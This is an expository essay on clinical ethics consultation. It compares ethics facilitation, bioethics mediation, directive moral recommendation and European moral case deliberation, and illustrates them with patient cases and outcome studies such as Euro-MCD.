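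ASBH offers no test for such remarks. It relies on consultants to know their own moral views and notice when those views are affecting the conversation. It also suggests setting an agenda that gives each party time to speak, and summarizing each party's position. These practices make it harder for a consultant to give one side all the attention, but a consultant could still summarize both sides fairly and then ask a leading question.

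The example also shows that supporting the right decision-maker can affect the decision. If the consultant persuades the family to stop pressing her, she will probably end treatment sooner. Facilitators can accept this, because without the pressure she can act on her own preference. But she may have agreed to wait because she cares about her family and wants to give them time. A consultant who assumes that she first said what she really wanted and agreed to wait only because of the pressure has already interpreted her values for her.

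### Mediation and the principled resolution

Bioethics mediation applies the methods of professional mediators to disputes over a patient's care. Its best-known advocates are Nancy Dubler, who directed the bioethics division at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, and Carol Liebman, who directed a mediation clinic at Columbia Law School. In *Bioethics Mediation*, they argue that mediation offers the best theoretical framework for resolving bioethics disputes and for training the people who resolve them.

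Mediators try to move people from their positions to the interests behind them. A daughter's position may be that the ventilator must stay on, while her interest is to avoid feeling that she abandoned her mother. The hospital may be able to meet that interest by, for example, giving her more time or letting her stay overnight.

*Mediation offers strategy for ethical conflicts* retells a case from Dubler and Liebman's book. Mrs. D, whose husband was gravely ill, first heard about his condition and the attempts to treat it. The mediator then asked about her own life and learned that she had no surviving children, no involved family and few close friends. Later in the discussion with the care team, Mrs. D asked for her rabbi's support. She then agreed that her husband would not want invasive measures and asked for palliative care only. The mediator helped her get support and consider what her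 husband would have wanted, without having to argue for either course.

A bioethics mediator aims for a "principled resolution", Dubler and Liebman's term for a consensus on a clear plan that falls within accepted ethical principles, the law and settled moral rules, whereas a commercial mediator can usually accept any lawful bargain. Dubler (2011), in *A "Principled Resolution"*, treats this concept as the foundation of bioethics mediation and applies it to disputes among clinicians, within families, and between clinicians and families. ASBH cites it with approval and includes mediation among the techniques that consultants may use.

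In *The Failure of the Consult Model* (2007), the bioethicist Autumn Fiester drew on the first national survey of American ethics consultation services to argue that it may be time to replace consultation with mediation. By 2014, in *Bioethics Mediation & the End of Clinical Ethics As We Know It*, she was defending mediation as the only ethically justifiable way to resolve conflicts over values in a pluralistic society. When the parties hold different but defensible values, a recommendation tends to make one of them the loser.

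In *Neglected Ends*, Fiester criticizes the practice of treating a consultation as complete once the consultant has made a recommendation. After a profound disagreement, stopping there can leave people with moral distress (the feeling of having taken part in something wrong) or other painful moral emotions. A nurse who thinks treatment is only prolonging a patient's death has to go on providing it after the consultant sides with the family. She may find this easier to bear if the family has heard her concern and she understands their reasons.

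This is a good reason to care about how a consultation ends, but it doesn't show that recommendations are always wrong. Someone usually has to give way in a bitter dispute, and a nurse who loses in mediation may feel no better than one who loses to a recommendation. Also, many consultations have no conflict to mediate. *Conflict Resolution in the Clinical Setting* (2015) describes ethics consultations as often more about conflict than moral puzzlement, but interpersonal conflict played a part in fewer than half of the consultations in Aachen. A physician who is unsure whether to offer a treatment needs help with the question itself. The Aachen data do fit Fiester's view on one point, since consultations with interpersonal conflict ended in a recommendation slightly less often than the rest.

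### When the parties can't agree

If facilitation doesn't produce agreement, ASBH tells consultants to ask who the ethically appropriate decision-maker is. This may be someone other than the patient or surrogate. For example, clinicians decide how to carry out a procedure, and an administrator may decide which treatments the hospital will provide. The parties need a dispute procedure or a court only when the rules don't identify a decision-maker, as with Mrs. Hale's two children.

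This step fits the theory well, because people who can't agree on what is right may still agree on who gets to decide, and the consultant can determine who that is from law and custom. Facilitation may still have been useful, because the people who lose will have been heard and will know the reasons for the decision.

The rules about who has authority to decide also affect the discussion before the decision. A patient who knows she can refuse treatment whatever her family thinks has little need to compromise, while a nurse without that authority has to persuade the others. An agreement between people with unequal power may therefore be less voluntary than it looks, which matters for a view that relies so heavily on agreement.

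### Agreement on a wrong answer

Critics object that people can agree on the wrong thing. A tired family may defer to a confident physician, or everyone may find it easier to continue treatment than to talk about death. The patient is often unconscious and can't object.

Ethics facilitation partly answers this objection by requiring any agreement to stay within the limits. If a family and a medical team agree to override a valid living will, the consultant should stop them. But the limits exclude only agreements that break a recognized rule. Suppose Mrs. Hale's children sincerely say they don't know what she would have wanted, and they agree to keep her on the ventilator indefinitely because neither wants to feel responsible for her death. They have broken no rule, but they may still have chosen badly for her.

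*The Moral Authority of Consensus* argues that an unforced consensus, reached after the people affected have openly discussed their values, is more likely than not to be morally correct in the situation at hand. It does not claim that such a consensus has absolute authority. The argument is plausible because discussion exposes mistakes that one person reasoning alone would miss, such as a misheard remark or an unexplained prognosis. It is weaker when the participants all want to avoid the same painful conclusion, since discussion may only reinforce their reluctance. It is hard to measure how often consensus is right, because that would require another way to find the right answer.

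The Aachen study offers indirect evidence. In more than ten years, the consultants never had to step in over an ethically unsupportable agreement. Flagrantly wrong agreements may be rare, or the consultants may have steered people away from them early on, as ethics facilitation requires. But the service that ran the meetings also judged the results, and its record doesn't show how often people settled on a poor but ethically acceptable choice.

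### Who sets the range of options

A more basic objection is that whoever decides which options are acceptable has already made a moral judgment. *Conflict Resolution in the Clinical Setting* argues that a bioethics mediator who restricts the outcomes becomes a party to the dispute. Gasparetto and colleagues distinguish four things a consultant might be neutral about: the parties, the arguments, the values and norms involved, and the outcome. They want consultants to treat the parties fairly and argue openly and objectively, but they reject neutrality about norms and outcomes, because a consultant who rules out an unethical plan is applying some norms and rejecting others.

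In a small experiment reported in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008) gave the same case to an American team and a Japanese team, each made up of a physician and an ethicist. The patient was a 92-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease who could no longer swallow and kept pulling out her feeding tube. Her daughter-in-law, who had cared for her, wanted no further invasive treatment. Her grandson, who lived abroad, would accept a surgically placed tube if it kept her from starving.

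Both teams used ethics facilitation and tried to find out what the patient would have wanted, yet they recommended different care. The American team advised comfort care only and another attempt to reach the grandson. The Japanese team advised having nutrition specialists look for ways to feed her by mouth, supported by a drip. It treated the daughter-in-law as the surrogate and did not consult the grandson.

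Nagao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to law and health policy. American law allowed doctors to stop treatment in such a case, but the case didn't meet the conditions Japanese courts had set for doing so. Japanese insurance also limited palliative care wards to a few diseases, such as cancer and AIDS. But the American physician's first reason for calling a feeding tube futile was that he wouldn't want one himself, and he cited medical evidence only after that. The study involved only four experts and one case, so it can't show how consultants in either country generally behave. It does show that two teams can follow the same method and reach different answers, partly because of public rules and partly because of personal judgment.

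The range of acceptable options can also vary within one country. ASBH expects consultants in religious hospitals to act consistently with the hospital's doctrine, such as the directives that govern Catholic health care. A patient might therefore hear about different options at two hospitals in the same city.

Facilitators can reply that legislatures, courts, professional bodies and hospitals set the limits, not the consultant, and that anyone can read and criticize those limits. This gives a family some protection against a consultant's prejudices, but it also ties the consultant to current convention. *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics* points out that ASBH's 2011 standards judged the "ethicality" of a consultation by whether the result conformed to established ethical standards. ASBH's example was the duty to tell patients about a serious medical error, a standard it described as relatively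 new. Before that standard took hold, a consultant who followed convention could presumably have listed not telling the patient among the acceptable options.

Some critics also doubt that these conventions are neutral between worldviews. The bioethicist Janet Malek argues that a consultant's religious beliefs have no place in a consultation. *Clinical Ethics Consultation and the Myth of Secular Space*, an article in the Christian bioethics periodical Dignitas, challenges the assumption that the field's consensus is free of worldview commitments. The American habit of putting autonomy first, for example, is a moral choice.

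The objection defeats the claim that facilitators are neutral, but ethics facilitation doesn't depend on that claim. Its supporters can defend the limits as public rules that a family can look up and challenge, unlike a consultant's private moral views. This defense is weaker in what Gasparetto and colleagues call "unsettled" cases, where no clear ethical or professional standard exists and the consultant has to use personal judgment to decide which options belong on the list. That judgment can constrain a family more than a recommendation they are free to reject, because they can't choose an option they never heard about.

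Consultants can reduce this hidden influence by saying where each limit comes from, whether from a statute, a hospital policy or their own reading of an unclear standard. Gasparetto and colleagues would also let them give a clearly labeled personal opinion as advice that the patient or family is free to reject. Frush and Curlin would make such advice a central part of the job.

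## The case for giving a moral recommendation

A patient who asks a surgeon whether to have an operation expects an opinion as well as a list of options. Supporters of directive counsel think people who bring a moral question to an ethics consultant should get an opinion too. The person entitled to decide can still reject that opinion, which distinguishes directive counsel from the authoritarian approach that ASBH rejected.

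### An argument from the aim of medicine

Frush and Curlin base their case on what consultants should learn. Medical educators speak of forming a student's professional identity, and some bioethicists want to train ethics consultants in the same way. Such training needs a goal, because nobody can tell whether it has worked without knowing what a good consultant achieves. From there the argument takes five steps:

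1. A profession needs a substantive aim, meaning some good that its members try to bring about and by which others can judge their work.
2. Ethics facilitation has no such aim. It supplies a procedure for helping people reach the decision they believe is right for them.
3. Medicine does have an aim, which is the patient's health.
4. Ethics consultants work within medicine and should share its aim.
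5. Consultants should therefore learn to recommend decisions that serve the patient's health, and to advise against decisions that damage it.

The argument starts from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's claim in *After Virtue* (1981) that some activities have goods of their own, which people can achieve only by meeting the activity's standards of excellence. Restoring patients to health is such a good, because it requires a physician to practice medicine well, while getting rich does not. Practicing well takes virtues such as honesty and courage, and a physician who merely carries out requests has little occasion to use them.

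According to the second step, facilitation erases the difference between a free decision and a good one. If a consultation succeeds whenever the right person has chosen freely, a consultant has no grounds for thinking the person chose badly. Frush and Curlin see the same trend among physicians who act as "providers of services" and supply whatever the patient wants.

The third step uses the physician Leon Kass's definition of health as "the well-working of the organism as a whole". Health in this sense is a fact about the body and doesn't depend on what the patient wants. The fourth step follows the bioethicist Andrea Thornton. A consultant who knows the law and negotiates well could use those skills for the hospital's convenience, and a commitment to the patient's health is supposed to prevent that.

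The second step is overstated, since ethics facilitation already excludes some agreements that people reach freely, such as a plan to override a valid living will. Facilitators can also say that protecting a patient's authority over her own body is a substantive good. The fourth step also needs more support. Chaplains and lawyers work in hospitals even though health is not the aim of their professions, and ethics consultants might be more like them than like physicians.

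Frush and Curlin expect the objection that people in a pluralistic society disagree too deeply for anyone to give moral advice, as the philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt concluded. He held that without a shared moral tradition, secular consultants can only establish who has given permission for what, and that a Catholic patient who wants real guidance should go to a Catholic consultant. Frush and Curlin agree with him that secular consultants aren't neutral, but they think the patient's health gives people of different beliefs enough common ground for advice.

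They ask the adviser for candor and humility. Candor means giving the reasons for a recommendation, presenting the counterarguments fairly and respecting the limits of one's own authority. Humility means accepting that reasonable people disagree about whether and how far to pursue health. The patient may still refuse any treatment, and clinicians may refuse to perform interventions they believe are contrary to the patient's health. Consultants would spend much of their time explaining these limits to people who overlook them, as facilitators also do.

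### Defenses that don't depend on health

Matthew Shea's *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics* supports giving moral advice because people who request a consultation often want to know what is right. Suppose a family worries that letting their grandfather "pull the plug" on himself means letting him commit suicide. A consultant can tell them what the courts have ruled and what the hospital's policy allows, but few such families are arguing about court rulings, as the philosopher David Adams points out in a passage Shea quotes.

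Mark Aulisio and Robert Arnold, two of the principal writers of ASBH's standards, reply that consultants should usually ask who is allowed to decide and set aside the question of whose view is true. In Aulisio's example, a Jehovah's Witness refuses a lifesaving blood transfusion, and the consultant has no business trying to change the patient's beliefs, because patients "have a right to be wrong". This is a good reason not to force a transfusion on him, but a weaker reason for silence, since a person can respect someone's right to decide and still tell him he is making a mistake.

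The clinical ethicist Abram Brummett argues against neutrality in *Secular Clinical Ethicists Should Not Be Neutral Toward All Religious Beliefs* (2021), using cases in which parents refuse treatment for a child on religious grounds. Consultants generally agree that parents may not refuse treatment that a child needs immediately to survive. Brummett examines three standards that ethicists use to justify overriding the parents: the child's best interest or protection from harm, the internal reasonability of the parents' view, and the child's right to an open future. He argues that all three fail because they stay neutral about whether the religious belief is true. Parents who think a transfusion would deprive their child of eternal life can accept the best-interest standard and still refuse. They can also answer the open-future standard by saying that the future that matters most comes after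 death.

On this view, a consultant who supports the transfusion has to reject the parents' claim about the world, at least for the purpose of medical decisions. In *The many metaphysical commitments of secular clinical ethics*, Brummett and Eberl find metaphysical commitments throughout the field's consensus. For example, a hospital that treats a patient with total brain failure as dead has taken a position on what death is.

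If Brummett is right, consultants can't cite neutrality as a reason to withhold advice. But his argument best supports recommendations that the profession already agrees on, and the profession has no consensus on whether Mrs. Hale should stay on her ventilator.

Lisa Rasmussen (2011) defends a more modest kind of advice in *An Ethics Expertise for Clinical Ethics Consultation*. She separates "moral expertise", which would be knowledge of a single moral truth that applies to everyone, from "ethics expertise", which is knowledge of how moral arguments work, what follows from different starting points and what other people have concluded about similar cases. She uses this distinction to answer critics of the field, who often argue that ethics consultation is illegitimate because consultants must claim moral expertise, a claim the critics consider absurd.

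Such a consultant might tell Mrs. Hale's daughter that if she wants to do what her mother would have chosen, her mother's remark about the nursing home should count for more than her own grief. The advice depends on that premise, and Rasmussen gives this dependence on premises as one reason a consultant's advice shouldn't bind anyone. Consultants also have to notice when they don't understand a patient's beliefs well enough. Jehovah's Witnesses disagree among themselves about some components of blood, so a patient who is unsure about them may need to talk to a religious leader.

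Rasmussen's account avoids claiming moral authority, but it is less helpful to people who don't know what their premises should be. The daughter may be asking whether she ought to put her mother's wishes ahead of her mother's survival. A consultant could expertly explain what follows from each answer and still not give her the guidance she wanted.

Gasparetto and colleagues would let the consultant go further and offer a moral opinion. They draw on Aristotle, who observed that people ask others to deliberate with them on important questions because they distrust their own judgment. The Greek word for such advice, *symboule*, combines "together" and "deliberation". The consultant's opinion should come out of a joint discussion of the medical facts and the patient's convictions and life story, so the consultant should not arrive with a verdict already prepared.

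### Intermediate positions

These proposals are hard to sort into "directive" and "nondirective". In *Taxonomizing Views of Clinical Ethics Expertise*, Brummett and Salter (2019) first ask whether clinical ethicists can offer justified, normative recommendations for active patient cases. If the answer is no, they ask why not and what consultants can offer instead. If the answer is yes, they ask how the consultant arrives at a recommendation, what kind of recommendation it is, what justifies it and how the consultant communicates it.

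Ethics facilitation counts as a "yes" because a facilitator who lists the acceptable options has to justify the list. The table compares six positions on two of the points on which they disagree.

| Position | What the consultant may offer | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Engelhardt | Help in establishing who has permitted what | The consent of the people involved |
| Ethics facilitation | The acceptable options, and a recommendation if only one is defensible | Law, policy and professional consensus |
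| Rasmussen | Advice that depends on the patient's or family's own premises | Knowledge of moral arguments and of what others have concluded |
| Brummett and Eberl | Moral recommendations | Professional consensus, including its assumptions about the world |
| Gasparetto and colleagues | A labeled personal opinion, even among several acceptable options | Reasons developed with the people involved |
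| Frush and Curlin | Counsel toward the patient's good | The aim of medicine |

Brummett (2022), in *Burying the basilisk of bioethics*, suggests that ethicists can claim a lot of moral knowledge about some questions and very little about others. So a consultant could, for example, firmly oppose lying to a patient but decline to say whether four months on a ventilator are worth living.

*Moral Normative Force and Clinical Ethics Expertise*, a commentary on the taxonomy, criticizes it for grouping together people who give practical recommendations and people who give moral ones. A recommendation to hold a family meeting is practical, while a recommendation to stop resuscitation because it will only harm the patient is moral. A nurse manager who knows the hospital's policies could recommend the meeting without any training in ethics. The commentary therefore calls people ethics experts only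 if they can justify moral recommendations. This gives some support to directive counsel, although running a fair meeting between angry relatives also takes skills that many people who know the policies lack.

### Can health settle the hard cases?

Frush and Curlin concede that people define health differently. The World Health Organization includes complete social well-being, while the philosopher Christopher Boorse's definition covers little more than statistically normal biological function. They also accept that medicine can pursue other goals, such as relieving suffering. They argue that physicians have managed without settling these disputes, because people can generally recognize whether a body is working. They add that medicine's authority is greatest when someone has an obvious injury or illness, such as pneumonia or a heart attack.

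But the questions that reach ethics consultants are rarely as easy as whether pneumonia is bad for a patient. They more often involve patients who can't fully recover, and whose families have to decide how much pain or dependence a small improvement is worth. The draft of ASBH's *Core Competencies 3rd edition* points out that judgments about the "best treatment" often depend on whether one starts from medical values or the patient's own.

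Many consultations also raise questions that a commitment to health does little to answer. The journalist Stacey Kusterbeck describes a survey of 95 ethics consultants and educators by Kelly Turner, a doctoral student at Saint Louis University, and colleagues. More than half of the respondents named each of these topics as frequent: whether a treatment is appropriate, informed consent and capacity, who the surrogate is, and discharge decisions. A commitment to health helps in judging whether a treatment is appropriate, but it can't identify a patient's surrogate.

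Humility is a sensible response to this disagreement, but it weakens the argument. Once a consultant accepts that reasonable people differ over how far to pursue health, the aim of medicine rules out few options in a hard case, and the consultant has to choose among the rest on some other basis.

### Advice that sounds like an order

Families usually meet an ethics consultant at one of the worst times of their lives. A patient's daughter who has slept badly in a waiting room for two weeks may hear "I think you should stop" as the hospital's decision. She may also be relieved that someone else has made it. Her legal right to refuse the advice is of little use if she doesn't feel able to exercise it.

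Even the more modest kinds of advice carry this risk. Rasmussen thinks knowing what others have concluded can help uncertain families, but warns consultants not to use professional consensus to coerce them. A sentence like "most ethicists would accept this" may put more pressure on a family than a consultant's personal opinion, because the family would have to disagree with a whole profession.

People who favor giving recommendations can answer that physicians face the same problem and still make them. It also helps if the consultant tells the family the best argument against the advice, which gives them some grounds for rejecting it. The consultant can also wait until everyone has spoken and then ask whether they want an opinion.

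Most of the evidence that people want advice comes from professionals, who are in a better position to reject it than relatives are. At Aachen, physicians' requests ended in a recommendation far more often than requests from other people. *Types of Ethical Problems and Expertise in Clinical Ethics Consultation in Psychiatry*, an interview study, found that participants were torn between wanting a neutral analyst who doesn't dictate solutions and wanting clear guidance. Mental health professionals especially wanted guidance. Neither finding shows how often an exhausted relative would feel free to refuse a recommendation.

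### One consultant's values

A family doesn't choose the consultant on call and never agreed to be guided by that person's morals. According to the sociologist John Evans, bioethicists defended their authority by promising to work from the values of the person deciding or of the whole public, not their own. An adviser who says which option is best seems to break that promise.

Frush and Curlin reply that nobody can keep the promise, because consultants' convictions affect their work whether they admit it or not. A family can allow for a bias more easily if the consultant has stated it. This is their best answer, and it doesn't depend on their view of health. But it justifies disclosing one's convictions, which a consultant could do without recommending anything.

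The problem is more serious if consultants would give conflicting advice. Respondents to Turner's survey named 451 references they used in their work, and 315 of these were each named by only one respondent. Some consultants were using different textbooks to make the same point. But two of the most frequently cited documents, both statements by professional societies, define potentially inappropriate treatment differently, so consultants could use them to support opposite recommendations about life support. Turner told Kusterbeck that such disagreement isn't necessarily an ethical concern if consultants are open about its source.

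A 1993 study by Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking found that ethics consultants varied in what they recommended for patients in a persistent vegetative state. Rasmussen suggests judging agreement instead by whether consultants rule out the same choices and identify a similar range of acceptable ones. That test is reasonable for a facilitator, but for a family that receives a single recommendation, it matters a great deal if the consultant on the next shift would have recommended the opposite. Better training might narrow the differences, although critics doubt that anyone can certify good moral judgment. Until then, a consultant who makes a recommendation should at least tell the family when colleagues would disagree.

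### What Mrs. Hale's children would hear

At the first meeting, a directive consultant would probably have advised Mrs. Hale's children to wait ten more days, as the facilitator did, because withdrawing the ventilator would be irreversible.

The two consultants would differ at the second meeting. Mrs. Hale hasn't improved, and staying on the ventilator would now require the windpipe operation. The facilitator would explain that both continuing and stopping are acceptable, and ask her children again what she would have wanted. The directive consultant might add that she thinks they should decline the operation and let their mother die in comfort. She would explain that the ventilator is unlikely to restore Mrs. Hale's abilities, and that Mrs. Hale's remark about the nursing home, though ambiguous, is the only evidence of her wishes. The consultant would then admit that the daughter may be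 right about the remark, and that a small chance of recovery remains.

Another consultant with the same commitment to health could recommend the operation, because the ventilator keeps Mrs. Hale's body working and death would end any chance of recovery. Kass's definition doesn't establish which consultant is right. The consultants disagree about how much a life with severe disability is worth to her and how to interpret one remark, and her children disagree about the same questions.

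In many other cases the two approaches would lead to the same advice. For example, both kinds of consultant would oppose a plan to deceive a patient or ignore a valid refusal. Brummett argues that much of the dispute comes from people using "moral recommendation" in different senses, and that some people who seem to disagree are describing different parts of ethics facilitation.

But while a facilitator and a directive consultant would both stop a surgeon from amputating a gangrenous foot against the will of a patient with capacity, only the directive consultant would also urge the patient to have the operation. They would differ more where the law allows physician-assisted suicide. A facilitator could include it among the acceptable options. Frush and Curlin regard it as contrary to the patient's health, so a consultant trained on their model would presumably advise against it, and a patient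 who asked for it would have to argue with the person the hospital had sent to help.

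## The case for having staff deliberate themselves: moral case deliberation in Europe

In moral case deliberation, the team does the reasoning itself, led by a facilitator, rather than calling in an outside consultant to help with its case. Bert Molewijk, Guy Widdershoven, Tineke Abma and other Dutch ethicists developed the approach. According to *Moral competence, moral teamwork and moral action* (de Snoo-Trimp, de Vet and colleagues, 2020), it has become a predominant kind of ethics support in northern Europe, especially in the Netherlands. A session usually lasts 45 to 90 minutes. Similar meetings are called "ethics rounds" or "ethics reflection groups".

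### Roots in hermeneutics and Socratic dialogue

Stolper, Molewijk and Widdershoven (2016), in *Bioethics education in clinical settings*, base the approach on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. They take from Aristotle the concept of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for. People acquire it through experience, and no set of rules can replace it. They also use the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's idea of a "fusion of horizons", in which people who each see a situation from a limited standpoint can exchange views and reach a richer understanding than any of them had before.

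The Socratic part is the claim that people already have moral knowledge but need someone to draw it out with questions, as a midwife helps with a birth. So if a nurse says that a patient's autonomy matters, the facilitator asks what she means by autonomy in this case and why she thinks it is important, rather than defining it for her.

Participants may bring up laws, professional codes or ethical theories, which can expose a weak assumption. But Stolper and colleagues don't treat these as the starting point or the final authority. The group's answer is provisional and applies only to the case discussed. It may help with a similar case later, but the staff would still have to think that case through.

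### The dilemma method in ten steps

The best-documented way to run a session is the dilemma method. Stolper and colleagues illustrate it with a session about Harry, a 56-year-old man with an intellectual disability. A year earlier he had moved out of his sheltered home so it could be renovated, and staff had promised him he would return. He was doing well in the new place, where he worked in the garden and people liked him. In his old village he had little to do and some people made fun of him, but he kept asking when he could go back.

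Twelve care workers and three of Harry's relatives met to discuss this, and a member of the institution's ethics committee facilitated. In the first step, she explained the procedure and agreed with the group that they would aim to understand the problem and find a way of dealing with it. A group that wants a decision, rather than only to understand its disagreement, has to stop comparing views early enough to make one.

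In the second step, Harry's personal supervisor, Marian, presented the case. The facilitator asked her to identify the moment when she had felt the problem most strongly, which the method calls the "moment of heat". Three days earlier, Harry had come up to her in the garden and asked about the renovation. It was nearly finished, and she hadn't known what to tell him.

The third step turned her unease into a question, "Do we have to do what is promised to Harry?", and a choice between two incompatible actions. If Marian let him move back, he would have less chance to help people and might face mockery again. If she made him stay, she would be refusing his wish, and he would keep repeating it. Stating the drawbacks of each option is supposed to teach participants that every choice in a real dilemma has them. In the fourth step, participants asked Marian factual questions, such as how firmly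 Harry expressed his wish, until they could imagine being in her position.

In the fifth step, the group listed the people and organizations with a stake in the case, what each of them valued, and the norm, or rule of action, that followed from each value. The table shows part of the list.

| Perspective | Value | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Marian | Honesty | I should tell Harry when the renovation is finished |
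| Team leader | Participation | We should foster Harry's contribution to social life |
| Harry | Independence | I must take part in decisions about where I live |
| Family | Protection | We must make sure Harry doesn't get into trouble |
| Institution | Self-determination | Our clients should decide about their own lives |

In the sixth step, the participants looked for alternatives, however impractical, and someone suggested a trial month in the old home. In the seventh, they each wrote down which option they thought was morally justified, the value that supported it, the value it would sacrifice, how they would limit that damage, and what they would need to act. Carleen, a physiotherapist, chose to let Harry return because of his self-determination, sacrificing some of his happiness. She would have gone with him to village meetings. John, a caregiver, chose to have him stay because he was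 happy there, and would have admitted to Harry that the staff couldn't keep their promise. Writing the answers down first probably makes it harder for junior staff to simply agree with the most senior person.

Most of the group, including all the relatives, wanted Harry to stay. In the eighth step, the facilitator asked Carleen what she meant by self-determination, and she said that people should be able to make choices, even ones that seem wrong. John thought that Harry kept asking because he believed people should keep their promises, and others agreed. The facilitator concluded that Harry's happiness was in conflict with trustworthiness, and no longer with self-determination.

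In the ninth step, the group made a plan. Harry would stay, and the caregiver who had made the promise would explain to him that it had been premature. If that didn't work, the group would meet again. In the tenth step, the participants evaluated the session and said they now knew better how to take Harry seriously without immediately doing what he asked.

### What the facilitator does

The facilitator has to explain the difference between a moral question and a practical one, notice when the group has forgotten someone, and ask critical questions if one person or idea dominates. She also tries to keep the session a dialogue, in which people examine each other's views rather than try to win a debate. She doesn't lecture the group or advise it on what to do. *Fostering moral reflectivity in community pharmacists through moral case deliberation*, a study that used the dilemma method outside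 hospitals, describes the role as activating the participants' moral skills without interfering with the content of the case. Participants don't have to reach a consensus.

But a facilitator can influence the result without giving an opinion. When Harry's wish counted as self-determination, the obvious way to respect it was to let him go home. Once the facilitator summed it up as a concern about trust, an honest explanation and an apology could address it, and the majority's preferred option became much easier to justify. The group had supplied the idea, and her summary may have been right, but she chose the words on the flip chart, much as an ethics consultant chooses which options to list.

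### Why the people who act should do the reasoning

Supporters of moral case deliberation think the people who have to act should develop moral competence themselves. If a consultant tells Marian to keep Harry where he is, she knows what to do about Harry but is no better prepared for the next resident who asks for something that seems bad for him. Working out an answer with her colleagues gives her practice in asking what a wish means and what would be lost with each choice. It also means she carries out a conclusion she helped to reach.

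The argument is stronger because staff rarely call a consultant, while nurses and physicians face smaller moral problems all the time. A method that helped them handle those problems better could do more good than excellent advice on a few cases. Demand for recommendations was lower on the Aachen wards with regular ethics rounds, which fits this view.

However, a consultant who explains the reasons for their advice can also teach. And the Socratic claim that the knowledge is already in the room is not always true. If Mrs. Hale's nurse and all her colleagues had mistakenly believed that the decision was the daughter's, they could have talked carefully and openly and still reached a plan that ignored the son. An ethics facilitator must correct a mistake like that. In a moral case deliberation, someone may well correct it too, but only if a participant or the facilitator happens to know the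 rule.

The sessions also take up a lot of working time. A 90-minute session with twelve people uses 18 staff hours, so hospitals tend to schedule sessions in advance, often monthly. Monthly sessions usually can't help a family that has to decide about a ventilator within days.

### What staff report: the Euro-MCD studies

In an early evaluation, participants in 50 sessions at a Dutch psychiatric hospital rated the sessions as very useful in 220 questionnaires, according to the review *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel*. Few studies examined what happened after the sessions. In 2014, Svantesson, Karlsson and colleagues pointed out in *Outcomes of Moral Case Deliberation* that quantitative studies using criteria set in advance had not detected any outcomes.

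They responded by building a questionnaire, the Euro-MCD. They collected 96 possible outcomes from the literature and reduced them to 26 with the help of 13 ethicists and ethics researchers from six countries. They tested the wording on 73 people, mostly health care staff. The outcomes fell into six groups: emotional support, collaboration, moral reflexivity (skill in analyzing moral problems), moral attitude, effects on the organization, and concrete results. Staff rated how important each outcome was to them and how far they had experienced it.

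Svantesson, de Snoo-Trimp and colleagues (2019) then used the questionnaire in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands for *Important outcomes of moral case deliberation*. Before their first session, 703 staff from 73 workplaces rated the outcomes. Each outcome was quite or very important to at least 76% of them. They gave the highest ratings to better collaboration and concrete results. Dutch staff rated most outcomes lower than Scandinavian staff did, and physicians rated most lower than other professions did.

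*Field-testing the Euro-MCD Instrument* (2020), published in *Nursing Ethics*, reports the outcomes staff experienced from moral case deliberation. A questionnaire was completed by 443 staff after four sessions and by 247 after eight. They mainly reported better collaboration with colleagues and improvements in their own moral reflexivity and attitude. They experienced the outcomes more strongly during the sessions than in their daily work, which matters because the argument for the method is about daily work.

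A companion article with the same main title, by de Snoo-Trimp, Molewijk and colleagues (2020), compares how important staff considered the 26 outcomes before and after moral case deliberation. Staff rated 21 of them as less important afterward. The share who considered being able to decide on concrete actions quite or very important fell from 92% to 82%. The researchers regard the changes as too small to be meaningful and suggest that some people had started with unrealistic expectations. That is plausible, but people who had hoped for decisions may instead have got fewer than they wanted and adjusted their hopes.

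The team published a revised questionnaire, the Euro-MCD 2.0, in the same year. Its 15 items are grouped under moral competence, moral teamwork and moral action. De Snoo-Trimp, de Vet and colleagues concluded that the old items were hard to disagree with because each described an improvement, such as "More open communication among co-workers". The new items describe the present, as in "We openly express our viewpoints in ethically difficult situations", so researchers can compare answers before and after a series of sessions. This is better, but respondents still judge themselves, and few will report that they listen to colleagues with a closed mind.

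The team also dropped some outcomes, including consensus and managing disagreements more constructively. Respondents had rated the item on disagreements low for both importance and experience, and the team decided it was perhaps too much to expect from a few sessions. Dropping it may be fair to the method, but if researchers remove a benefit from the questionnaire because participants don't experience it, later studies that use the questionnaire can't show that the benefit is missing.

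Self-reports have other limits. Of the 756 people who answered the importance questions beforehand, only 273 answered them again afterward, and those who stayed may have liked the sessions more than those who dropped out. The studies had no comparison group, so a new manager or a quieter season could have produced some of the improvement. Several of the researchers had helped develop the method. Above all, a nurse can sincerely report that she now sees several perspectives on a case without treating any patient differently. Haan, van Gurp and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings*, reviewed 25 empirical papers and described the evidence of actual impact as limited.

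Randomized studies have found more modest benefits. Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), in *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, assigned nine Swedish hospital wards either to hold similar meetings monthly for six months or to carry on as usual. Among the 58 staff who answered all three surveys, moral distress didn't differ significantly between the groups over time. The wards with meetings rated their ethical climate higher, partly because ratings on the other wards fell. In a Dutch trial with intensive care teams by Kok, Zegers and colleagues (2023), moral case deliberation had little effect on emotional exhaustion, according to the meta-analysis *Individual-Focused Interventions for Physician Burnout*. These results count against promoting the sessions mainly as a remedy for stress, but they don't refute the argument about competence, since neither burnout nor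 distress measures how well people reason.

### Other arrangements in Europe

Many European hospitals combine group discussion with advice. In the Austrian model that Masel and colleagues describe, the treating team and the ethics consultants meet at a round table. The moderator may only help people reflect, or may actively defend a wish the patient has expressed. The meeting ends with a recommendation that goes into the patient's record, but the treating team remains responsible for what it does. The service avoids the words "solution" and "consensus" because many of its cases have no simple solution.

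Germany has no binding rules on how to organize or staff an ethics service. A professional association, the Academy for Ethics in Medicine, recommends formal training for consultants, but people can work as consultants without it, as Seifart, Engelhardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*. They surveyed German hospices and palliative teams that visit patients at home, and received 277 replies in 2021. About two-thirds used ethics consultation, mostly fewer than five times a year. Respondents from the home-visiting teams rated its usefulness at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but their satisfaction with the available services at 6.

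Teams that included a trained ethics consultant used consultation more. Of the hospices with a trained consultant, 41% had six or more consultations a year, compared with 29% of those without one. Training may help staff recognize a moral problem and know whom to ask, or teams with more problems may be more likely to have someone trained.

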